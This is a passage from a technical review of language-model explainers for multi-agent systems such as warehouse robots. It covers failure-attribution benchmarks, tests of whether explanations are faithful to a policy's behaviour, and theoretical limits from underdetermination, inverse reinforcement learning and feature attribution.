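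Engineers can remove private facts from the evidence before the language model receives it. This is safer than instructing the model not to reveal them, because the model cannot repeat facts it never received. But a private fact may be the actual reason for the decision, in which case the model can say little more than that another robot had priority. To prevent someone from working out the private fact through a series of questions, the system would also have to limit its answers or make them less precise.

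The simulations of Orner and colleagues can leak private information less obviously, through the correlations they produce. In the robbery game, each agent has a private personality, such as a con artist or an honest "simple person". If the program simulates all three agents with their real personalities, a player who sees the correlations learns something about the hidden personalities. The program could use assumed personalities instead, but the explanation would then describe opponents who may not exist. The evaluations of AXIS, OptiChat and the rescue-team explainer measured correctness or usefulness, not what private information the text revealed, so the size of this problem is unknown.

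### Can a language model find the agent at fault?

After a failure, people often want to know which agent was responsible. Most of the evidence on whether language models can identify that agent comes from systems whose agents are also language models, so it applies only indirectly to robots with conventional policies. Language-model agents produce readable messages, whereas a warehouse log consists mostly of positions and times.

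*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks, 126 from teams assembled by an algorithm and 58 from one team designed by hand. For each log, three experts agreed on one responsible agent and on the step of its *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took them 84 hours in total, and they were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

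Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the error in each log in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent responsible, while the other two methods were better at finding the step where the error occurred. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest complete results. Its method links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used, traces the failure back through these links, and looks for agents stuck in a loop. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges which correction would have made the task succeed.

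*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports baseline scores for rules that don't use the log's content, such as always blaming the last step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the method does not receive the correct solution to the task.

| Method | Agent, hand-designed team | Step, hand-designed team | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
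|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Best fixed rule (Naagarajan and Streif) | – | 12 | – | 16 |
| Best 2025 method in each column (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) | 53.4 | 8.8 | 51.1 | 16.6 |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

On the hand-designed team, the best 2025 method found the correct step less often than a fixed rule that doesn't use the log, and on the assembled teams it did slightly worse than random choice. The newer method clearly beats both the fixed rules and random choice, but it still picks the wrong step in at least half of the logs. On the hand-designed team, it beats the previous best method by 3.45 percentage points, or two logs out of 58.

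In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) trace the handoffs between agents backwards from the final result. With DeepSeek and GLM models, their method beats the most accurate earlier method by roughly 2 to 3 points in each of four settings, using a third of the processing or less. They also ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Who&When, but their models received the correct solutions on this benchmark, so the results are not comparable with those in the table.

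A language model can name the agent responsible for a failure and still miss the step where it went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 59.8% of the hand-designed team's logs but found the mistaken step in only 6.9% when it read each log all at once. An engineer who acted on such answers would often examine the right agent but change something that hadn't caused the failure.

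*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of why the faulty step can be hard to find. A program correctly works out that the two birthplaces of US presidents farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. Another agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. A link between the two steps shows where the information came from, but not that the second agent misread it. Giving the language model such links produced mixed results. When the model also checked how each agent used what it received, step accuracy rose by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets of logs.

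Some logs don't contain the information needed for this check. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) reports that existing benchmarks record what agents produced but not the inputs and context they received. In such records, an agent that answered sensibly from bad information looks the same as one that ignored good information.

### Is there always one agent at fault?

Who&When labels a single agent as responsible for each failure, even though several agents made mistakes in many of its logs. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81.1% of the 143 logs in another benchmark, TRAIL, contain more than one marked error. In their own single-agent tests, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of 596 failures. In the rest, the agent had typically given up while it could still have reached the goal. For multi-agent systems, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*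 (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 1,600 logs, which found that poor coordination and flawed system design do as much harm as errors by individual models.

The two corridors show how the definition of a decisive error can fail. Suppose robot 7 stops first and robot 12 stops a moment later. In the wide corridor, correcting either stop prevents the delay, and the rule of choosing the earliest error puts all the blame on robot 7. In the narrow corridor, correcting only one stop does not prevent the delay, so there is no decisive error. The original definition avoids this by assuming that later actions become correct too, but then robot 7 takes the blame in both corridors, and the explainer again gives the same explanation for both. If the robots stop at the same moment, there is no earliest error. This does not arise in Who&When because only one agent acts at a time in its systems.

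Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object more generally that nobody can distinguish a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished log. They want researchers to restore the system to an earlier moment, change only the suspected factor and let it run on. Even this can mislead if the saved state is incomplete. In a test without a language model, they saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The warehouse's repair step also uses random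 numbers, so engineers should compare a replay with the original log and not just with other replays.

*Who&When Pro* builds a benchmark in a more controlled way, by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes. Because each failure has only one inserted error, the benchmark cannot test whether language models recognise causes that produce a failure only in combination.

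### More agents

The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of agents. If 19 robots each have five possible moves, they have about 19 trillion joint moves at every step. An exact Shapley calculation would need results for all 524,288 subsets of the robots, although a program can estimate each robot's share from a sample of the orders in which robots could join the group. There are only 171 pairs of robots to score, but pair scores miss a blockage that takes three robots to create.

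Gross and colleagues tested their landmark game with two to six agents. When the agents shared a network, the genetic algorithm with DisQ produced failures in 26.4% of its runs with four agents, 22.0% with five and 5.5% with six. The rate with six agents was hardly above the rate for random starts. But the rate was also low with three agents (5.9%), so the drop at six may have more to do with that particular team than with its size.

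More agents usually produce longer logs, which adds to the difficulty. On the longest Who&When logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three 2025 methods found the decisive step in close to 0% of cases. But the benchmark did not vary the number of agents separately from log length.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a language model's explanations stay correct as the number of agents gradually increases. AXIS handled up to five vehicles, and the 19-robot warehouse explanations of Boggess and colleagues used templates. An explainer for a large warehouse might limit the number of combinations by considering only the robots near the junction. It would then miss a robot on the far side of the building that had delayed robot 12 a few minutes earlier, even though robots 7 and 12 would never have met without that delay.

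## How often do the explanations match what the system does?

An explanation of one decision usually has implications for others. If robot 7 waited because robot 12 came from a more crowded aisle, then robot 7 should cross without stopping when robot 12's aisle is empty. Researchers use such implications to measure faithfulness. They derive several predictions from the explanation, change the situation as each prediction requires, run the real policy and count the predictions that come true. The score is

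*F* = (1/*n*) Σ 1[π(*s*ᵢ) = *a*ᵢ], summed over the predictions *i* = 1 to *n*

Here *s*ᵢ is a changed situation, *a*ᵢ is the action the explanation implies for it, and π is the policy. The bracket is 1 if the policy takes that action and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an engineer tests the crowded-aisle explanation in five simulated scenes:

| Change to the scene | What the explanation implies for robot 7 | What robot 7 does | Match? |
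|---|---|---|---|
| Empty robot 12's aisle | Cross | Cross | Yes |
| Add two robots to robot 12's aisle | Wait | Wait | Yes |
| Make robot 7's aisle the more crowded one | Cross | Wait | No |
| Move both robots to another junction with the same crowding | Wait | Wait | Yes |
| Give robot 7 a heavier load | Wait | Cross | No |

Three of the five predictions came true, so the score is 0.6. But robot 7 waited in three of the five scenes, so the remark "robot 7 always waits" would also score 0.6. The score is hard to interpret without such a comparison.

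### Testing each claim before the user reads it

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) use the same principle to improve explanations and to score them. Their method, FAX (Faithful Agentic XAI, where XAI means explainable AI), treats an explainer's draft as a set of hypotheses about the policy. They tested it on single agents in Crafter, the survival game that Admoni and colleagues used for their policy summaries.

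The agents follow three neural-network policies trained with different rewards. Diamond Seeker earns more for progress towards finding diamonds, Item Hoarder earns more for a large inventory, and Pacifist loses reward when it attacks monsters. General knowledge of the game doesn't reveal these preferences, so a faithful explanation has to reflect the particular policy.

The explainer is Qwen3-32B, an open language model. It receives the user's question, a description of the state, the policy's chosen action and the policy's relative ratings of its top actions. It can use four tools:

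- SHAP scores how strongly each input pushed the decision.
- An episode summary picks out the five most important moments of the game so far.
- A counterfactual search looks for small changes to the state that would change the action.
- A state editor changes any of 104 named features, such as the amount of wood the agent carries, and runs the policy on the result.

Kim and colleagues call the counterfactual search and the state editor *inherently faithful*, because both report what the policy actually did on a changed state. SHAP and the episode summary rely on indirect calculations, so they can suggest a claim but can't confirm it. After the explainer has used the tools and drafted an answer, the testing begins:

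1. The explainer splits the draft into separate claims about the policy's behaviour.
2. It notes the support for each claim. It marks a claim for testing if the support comes only from SHAP, the episode summary or its own general knowledge, or if the claim conflicts with the visible state.
3. For each marked claim, it plans up to three runs of the state editor or the counterfactual search, preferably ones whose results could contradict the claim.
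4. It runs them and labels the claim corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
5. It writes the final answer. Corroborated claims stay, refuted claims go or get rewritten, and inconclusive claims either go or appear with a warning that they are uncertain.

For example, a draft explanation might be that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritized gathering iron. If the state editor removes the iron and the policy still makes the pickaxe, the test refutes the explanation.

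The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question. Some questions ask why the policy did something or what it plans to do. Others ask what it would do if, say, its pickaxe disappeared, or when it would sleep or attack a monster. Each method answered every question three times. Qwen3-32B, in a second role, then derived five predictions from each answer, and a program ran the policy to see which came true. The language model also rated how fluent the answers were.

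| Method | Why | What if | When | Plan | Average faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of tool outputs | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Plain language model, no tools | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model using the tools freely | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Language model using the tools in fixed stages | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
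| Fixed stages and self-reflection | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Fixed stages and claim testing | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The plain language model's answers read almost perfectly, but its predictions failed about six times in seven. Giving it tools made little difference. The five methods without claim testing averaged between 0.14 and 0.20, and an average could move by 0.03 or 0.04 between runs, so their ranking is unreliable. Access to good evidence was not enough, because the explainer could already run the state editor while drafting, yet scores rose only when it had to check particular claims.

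Claim testing also adds a second round of writing, which might have improved the answers by itself. To check this, Kim and colleagues took the same drafts and asked the language model to consider what to keep, revise or remove, without any tools. They scored all the versions together. The tested answers averaged 0.40. The reflected answers and the untouched drafts both averaged 0.18, so reflection without new evidence had no measurable benefit here. The tested version beat the reflected one in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

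Testing is expensive. It used about 38,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, compared with 14,900 for the same stages without it.

### What a score of 0.46 means

With claim testing, the policy took the predicted action for 46% of the predictions that the evaluator drew from the explanations. A random guess among Crafter's 17 possible actions would be right only about 6% of the time. The 46% is not the share of statements that were true, because "The agent is gathering wood" may be true and still lead the evaluator to predict a step left when the policy steps up. It is also not the share of stated reasons that were correct, because a wrong reason can imply the right action.

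The score also depends on the evaluator. Claim testing scored 0.46 in the main run, 0.40 in the run that included the reflected answers, and 0.28 when the smaller Qwen3-8B derived the predictions. The method ranked first each time, so the scores can rank methods within one run, but 0.46 is not comparable with a figure from another study.

Each explanation also gets its own set of tests, and some sets are easier than others. This may favor claim testing. A tested answer can report what the policy did after a change made with the state editor. The evaluator uses the same editor for its predictions, so it may repeat an experiment whose result it has just read. In a separate experiment on tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave only 0.3 of the normal weight to predictions that copied a change stated in the explanation. They describe no such correction for Crafter.

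The study also did not include, for comparison, an explainer that gets the same number of extra policy runs without aiming them at particular claims, so some of the gain might come from seeing more of the policy's behaviour. It had no human readers, and the explainer and both evaluators belong to the same family of models.

The improvement from 0.17 to 0.46 still matters, but even with the tested explanations, an operator who drew the same predictions as the evaluator would be wrong more than half the time.

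### Why familiar tasks can flatter an explainer

The experiment on tabular data shows how a language model can score well without knowing anything about the system. Kim and colleagues used three predictors, trained on well-known datasets, that estimate whether a patient has diabetes, a borrower is a good credit risk or a defendant will reoffend. A prediction counted as correct if changing the input moved the estimate in the direction the explanation implied, so guessing would score about 0.5.

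The language model without tools scored 0.74, higher than every other method, including claim testing at 0.70. A language model has learned from its training that high blood glucose is a sign of diabetes, and a predictor trained on patient records learns the same thing. The explainer can therefore describe the predictor correctly just by describing diabetes in general.

To break this link, Kim and colleagues removed each predictor's most important input (glucose, loan amount or number of prior crimes) and retrained it. The plain model's average fell to 0.60 in the tables, although the paper's text gives 0.68. Claim testing scored 0.71.

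Most of the drop came from the reoffending data. On the diabetes data, the plain model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.79 even though the predictor could no longer use glucose, perhaps because the remaining inputs also matched medical common sense. The plain model's prompt also lacked a description of the dataset that most of the other methods received. The experiment is therefore better evidence that prior knowledge can inflate a score than of the size of the effect.

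The same effect helped GPT-4 with the more sensible rescue agents. A company that tests a warehouse explainer should therefore include some planners with odd habits, such as one that always favours even-numbered robots.

### Checking the text against the scores

Many explainers turn SHAP scores or similar evidence into prose without testing the resulting claims on the system. At most, someone checks whether the prose matches the evidence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that any such explainer needs a verification step, because language models can leave out parts of the evidence, over-interpret it or invent causes.

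*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system that makes this check automatically. A language model called the narrator writes a paragraph about the four inputs with the largest SHAP values. A second language model extracts from the paragraph each input's rank in importance, its value, and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. An ordinary program compares these details with the SHAP table and reports the mismatches, and the narrator then rewrites the paragraph. Some versions of the system add a critic that gives the narrator instructions for fixing each mistake.

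The test used 100 predictions from five datasets, including whether a student would pass an exam and whether a footballer would be man of the match. The starting paragraphs were the worst of four batches, chosen to leave room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no critic, the number of paragraphs with at least one mismatch fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two.

With the critic, 8 or 9 paragraphs still had reported mismatches after two rewrites, depending on the version. Some were false alarms, where the second model had misread an acceptable paragraph. In one genuine case, a paragraph listed the inputs in the right order but introduced the least important one with "most critically". The critic's instructions to the narrator were to reorder the sentences, which were already in order, and to change nothing else, so the mistake stayed.

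Adding another language model to smooth the prose left 28 or 25 paragraphs with mismatches, close to the original 30. Its feedback to the narrator sometimes called for grouping similar inputs, which changed their apparent ranking, or for reversing an effect that seemed to defy common sense. Editing for style can therefore undo much of the improvement from a faithfulness check, so a deployed system should run the check last.

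Narrators also overrode surprising evidence without being prompted to. In the student data, one student's SHAP table showed that a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the narrator wrote that it lowered the chance. This kind of check is good at catching that error but is less strict about numbers. If a paragraph replaces a value with a word such as "many", the program counts the value as correct.

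He and Martens assume that the SHAP table accurately describes the predictor. A paragraph that fully matches the table therefore has all of the table's weaknesses, such as the equal Shapley values for robots 7 and 12 in both corridors.

FAX instead uses SHAP as a source of claims that the explainer must then test on the policy. This catches different errors than comparing the text with a table does, and a system could use both checks. The comparison requires no simulator and works on old decisions, while claim testing requires a policy that engineers can still run and inputs they can edit.

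### Swapping in a random predictor

Another control tests whether the explainer uses its evidence at all. In *DISSOLVR*, Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) built a predictor from thousands of small decision trees to estimate how well a chemical dissolves in a given liquid. A language model explains the estimates using SHAP values, paths through the trees and scores for how the chemical and the liquid interact. Because the language model has learned plenty of chemistry in training, it might write a convincing explanation whatever the predictor had done.

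Ramani and colleagues therefore replaced the trained predictor with a randomly initialised copy and kept the prompts the same. For 30 samples, a language model compared the explanations produced with the two predictors and rated their agreement from 1 to 5.

| What the judge compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Conclusions | 1.37 |
| Reasoning | 1.53 |
| Causes named | 1.90 |
| Topics covered | 2.53 |
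| Average of the four | 1.83 |

Low agreement is good here, because an explainer that recited general chemistry would have written much the same text for both predictors. The control supports the claim that the text changes when the evidence changes, which is weaker than Ramani and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations are strictly faithful to the evidence. An explainer that reversed every SHAP value would also produce different texts for the two predictors, and so would one that accurately repeated a misleading table.

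The control also doesn't show that the explanations depend on the SHAP values, because the prompts include the predicted solubility, which presumably changed when the predictor did. An explainer could ignore the SHAP values and make up chemistry to fit the prediction, and the explanations would still disagree. Ramani and colleagues also give no figure for how closely two explanations of the same trained predictor agree, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation in the language model's writing.

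A stricter control would keep the decision fixed and change only the evidence. In the warehouse, engineers could leave "robot 7 waited" in the record but swap the ranks or change the flag that marks a wait as coming from the repair step. If the explainer still gives the crowded aisle as the reason, it isn't using the record. Kim and colleagues give a similar example, in which two policies take the same action in the same state but have learned different decision rules. With claim testing, the explainer wrote different explanations for the two.

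### When models explain their own answers

The most encouraging results on faithfulness come from language models that explain their own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted the model's answer to a question that differed from the original in at most two details. They did this with and without the explanation for 7,000 pairs of questions.

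If *A*₁ is the predictors' accuracy with the explanation and *A*₀ is their accuracy without it, the *simulatability gain* is *A*₁ − *A*₀. The study also reports the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

For example, a rise from 70% to 79% is 9 of the 30 percentage points available, so the normalised gain is 30%. This design handles familiar tasks better than a raw score does, because the predictors have the same general knowledge in both conditions.

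Explanations helped for all 18 models. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. That share varied widely by subject, from an average of 42.8% on questions about diabetes to 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

About 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it preferred not to take active measures, but when the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

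We can't infer from these gains how well a language model would explain the warehouse planner. A model that explains its own answer may have some access to what produced it, while the operator's explainer has only the evidence it is given. Mayne and colleagues measured how much that access helps by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, and the substitutes kept about nine-tenths of the benefit.

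This result is weaker support for outside explainers than it first appears, because the substitutes came from other language models, which had learned from similar text and reached the same answer to the same question. Such a model can explain another's diagnosis by explaining its own. It can't do that for robot 7, because it never planned the robots' routes and there is no reason to expect its choices to resemble the ranking network's. The plain language model in Crafter was in the same position and scored 0.14.

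Self-explanations also look less reliable in other tests. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026), three language models decided whether two records, such as one shop's listing for a Nikon D850 and another's for a Nikon D750, describe the same thing. The models also had to score the importance of each part of the records and suggest a change that would reverse their decision.

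Across ten datasets, the explanations were often unstable when the prompt changed and only weakly faithful. Their importance scores also agreed poorly with evidence from changes that reversed a decision. These tests are stricter than those in the study by Mayne and colleagues, since an explanation can help someone predict the next answer even if its importance scores are wrong.

Methods that repeatedly changed the records and reran the language model were much more trustworthy, but they also needed much more computation. Teofili and colleagues therefore built a hybrid method that uses the model's own explanation to choose which changes to test. It matched the quality of the slower methods with as little as a tenth of the computation. As in FAX, the language model's explanation is useful mainly as a source of ideas to test.

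Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that language models can be tested reliably by changing their inputs. The same prompt can produce different answers, removing a comma can change a decision, and a model may keep classifying the mood of a text after every emotional word is removed. Conventional systems avoid some of these problems. A trained policy that always takes its highest-rated action does the same thing each time it is in the same state, and punctuation doesn't affect it. It can still behave strangely in an edited state unlike anything in its training, so engineers should only make edits that produce situations that could really occur.

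### Claim tests with several agents

The Crafter tests ran one policy on one edited state. The judge in the AXIS driving study also used explanations to predict vehicles' actions, with uneven results. However, AXIS didn't test the individual claims in its drafts. Applying claim testing to a multi-agent system would require some changes.

A single run can't confirm or refute a claim about a wait that the random repair step inserted, so engineers would have to run each test many times and compare frequencies. Randomness also limits the score any explanation can reach. If a fair coin decides a share *q* of the test situations, even a perfect explanation will average at most 1 − *q*/2.

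Mayne and colleagues estimated such a limit for two language models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved a normalised gain of 35.6%, compared with a limit of 77.8% due to its inconsistency. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 34.9% and 91.0%. Inconsistent answers therefore accounted for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%. Engineers could estimate the limit for a warehouse by replaying unchanged scenes with different random numbers.

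A test must also change only the cause that the explanation gives. Suppose the explanation is that robot 7 waited because its sensors detected robot 12. Removing robot 12 changes what robot 7 detects, but it also frees the junction and may send other robots along new routes. To test the explanation, the program has to hide robot 12 from robot 7's sensors and change nothing else.

Claim testing could also reject a true claim in the narrow corridor, where either of the two stopped robots is enough to delay the order. Under FAX's rule, a claim fails if removing the supposed cause changes nothing, so an explainer that removed one robot at a time would drop both from the explanation. The operator would then read that the order was late but not what blocked it. Removing both robots together would reveal the cause. FAX's limit of three tool calls per claim allows that test, but the explainer would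 have to include it in its plan.

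## What can no after-the-fact explanation establish?

An explanation can pass every test and still be wrong, because a different explanation might pass the same tests. Suppose a trained policy decides which of two robots crosses a warehouse junction first. Engineers can't read the policy, so they look for a rule that fits its log, and they find two. Under the *battery rule*, the robot with less battery crosses first. Under the *right-hand rule*, each robot gives way to any robot on its right.

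All the logged traffic comes from the south or the east. Robots from the south have just left the chargers, while robots from the east are returning from long trips. Robots from the south drive north, so a robot from the east is always on their right, and it always has less battery.

| Meeting | Battery, robot 7 (from the south) | Battery, robot 12 (from the east) | Battery rule: first to cross | Right-hand rule: first to cross | What happened |
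|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | 95% | 40% | Robot 12 | Robot 12 | Robot 12 |
| Logged | 88% | 22% | Robot 12 | Robot 12 | Robot 12 |
| Logged | 91% | 57% | Robot 12 | Robot 12 | Robot 12 |
| Simulated, with new battery levels | 30% | 90% | Robot 7 | Robot 12 | Robot 12 |

If the log contains 2,000 meetings like the first three, nobody can tell from it which rule the policy follows. A longer log wouldn't help as long as the chargers stay where they are. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits more than one account. A language model given the log can write a convincing paragraph about either rule, and it may well give the battery rule, since letting a robot with a low battery through sounds sensible.

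In the simulated meeting in the last row, robot 12 has more battery and still crosses first, so the battery rule is wrong. The result fits the right-hand rule but doesn't prove it, because "the robot from the east aisle crosses first" predicts the same outcome. Engineers could test the east-aisle rule with a robot from the north, which would be on robot 12's right. They would then have to consider rules with exceptions, such as giving way to the right unless the other robot is empty.

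### Running out of experiments

Each experiment eliminates the rules that predicted a different result, but there are too many to eliminate them all. A policy whose input is 30 yes-or-no features has 2³⁰ possible input states, about 1.07 billion. Testing one per second would take 34 years. A simulator that tested a thousand per second would finish in under two weeks, so exhaustive testing is sometimes possible for a small policy. With 40 features, the same simulator would need about 35 years, and real policies often have even more possible inputs because they take in the exact positions of many robots.

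Suppose the engineers test a million of the billion states. In each of the remaining 1,072,741,824 states, the policy could send either robot first, so 2^1,072,741,824 rules still fit every test result. Most of these rules are absurd, and engineers reasonably prefer the simple ones, but training does not guarantee that a network follows a simple rule. People often want an explanation because they suspect an odd exception.

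This difficulty arises when someone has to infer the reason from behaviour, so it does not apply to parts of the system that engineers can read, such as the repair step.

### What 300 passed tests are worth

Random tests can still limit how often a claim is wrong. Suppose a claim gives the wrong prediction in a share *p* of meetings. The chance that it passes *n* independent random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence:

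*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 tests without a failure put the error rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. These limits are close to 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, an approximation known as the *rule of three*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with warning in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

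The limit is fairly loose when there are few tests. FAX, the claim-testing method of Kim and colleagues, plans at most three runs per claim. If those were random tests, passing all three would show only that the claim was wrong less than 63% of the time. FAX instead chooses runs that could contradict the claim, which is better for finding mistakes, but the formula no longer applies.

Testing many claims also weakens the result. A claim that is wrong in 1% of meetings has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. If a language model proposes a hundred such claims, about five will pass. If it rewrites a failed claim to fit the test results, the engineers need fresh tests for the new version.

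The tests must also be independent and come from the conditions in which the system operates. Three hundred meetings from one afternoon may all belong to the same traffic jam, and would then count as far fewer than 300 independent tests.

The battery rule and the right-hand rule agree in every meeting under normal conditions, so even with perfect random sampling, both would pass whether there were 300 tests or three million. The bound limits how often a rule's predictions are wrong, but two rules can make the same predictions for different reasons.

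### Rare meetings and new layouts

Suppose the policy follows the right-hand rule, but the explanation everyone received describes the battery rule. About once in 10,000 meetings, a blocked aisle elsewhere diverts traffic and four robots reach the junction at the same time, one from each side. The battery rule would let the robot with the least battery cross first, but under the right-hand rule every robot has another on its right, so all four wait and the junction jams.

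A random sample of 300 meetings has only a 3% chance of including such a case. The engineers would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They could instead simulate 300 four-robot meetings, and the bound would apply to meetings of that kind. But they can do this only for situations someone has thought of.

A bigger problem is that an explanation can fail when conditions change. If the company moves the chargers to the east side, robots from the east will arrive with full batteries. The battery rule, which gave the right answer in all 2,000 logged meetings, will then give the wrong one nearly every time. The earlier tests were sound, but they covered only the old charger layout.

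In a multi-agent system, the conditions an agent faces can change even when the physical environment stays the same. If engineers retrain robot 12, robot 7 will meet it in new situations, though robot 7's own policy hasn't changed. A claim about robot 7 that passed its tests last month may therefore need testing again.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

Explainers often mention goals as well as rules, for example by saying that robot 7 waited "to keep traffic moving". Even if the engineers could test every state and knew the policy completely, they couldn't work out the robot's goal from its behaviour alone.

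*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring an agent's reward, the quantity it tries to maximise, from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the basic difficulty that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is zero for everything, so all actions are equally good and any behaviour is optimal.

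Ng and Russell assumed that the agent acts optimally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent by a reward *R* and a planner *p* that turns the reward into a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. An observer who sees only π has to infer both *R* and *p*. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, since a planner can ignore the reward and always output π.

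Four of the possible accounts of robot 7 look like this:

| Supposed goal | How the robot would pursue it |
|---|---|
| Keep traffic moving | It chooses good actions for this goal |
| Block traffic | It always chooses the worst actions for this goal |
| None | It follows a fixed list of actions |
| Take exactly the actions it takes | It takes whichever action earns the most immediate reward |

All four predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no experiment on the policy can tell them apart.

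Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The second account takes barely more code than the first, because it only reverses two signs. The last two are probably simpler than any realistic account of an agent with biases and limits. These results depend on the choice of programming language, and they call some of them semi-formal. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which goals or mistakes are reasonable, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone.

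In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that observers can identify the reward for a certain class of noisy agents if they see the agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different weightings of future against immediate reward. But this requires knowing how the agent turns rewards into actions. The standard assumptions about this are wrong in most situations, according to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023).

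Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human preferences. Warehouse engineers are in a better position because they wrote the score that their planner maximises and know which reward they used to train the network. But a network does not always learn what its training reward encouraged. An explanation that robot 7 waited to keep traffic moving may reflect the designers' intention or the explainer's own assumption about sensible behaviour. GPT-4 made such an assumption when it described exploring agents as rescuers.

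### Scores that fit opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and similar methods often have the same problem, even though they look inside the policy's calculations, or at least at its numerical outputs. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

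A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a network gives each robot a priority that depends only on its battery, and the four battery levels below are equally common. With one input, the SHAP score is simply the current output minus the average output. Here are three networks that an engineer might have trained:

| Battery | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
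| 40% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 60% (now) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Average priority | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SHAP score now | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Effect of charging from 60% to 80% | +2 | 0 | −2 |

The score is +1 in all three cases. An explainer would probably write that the robot's battery level raised its priority, which is true compared with the average. A reader would naturally conclude that charging the robot would raise its priority further. Charging would do so in network A, but it would have no effect in B and would lower the priority in C.

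Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general for sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks. For any two ways a model might respond to an input near its current value, there are two models that respond in those ways and receive the same score. Someone who uses only the score to decide between the two responses therefore faces the limit

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where specificity and sensitivity are the worst-case chances of recognising the first and the second response correctly. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1.

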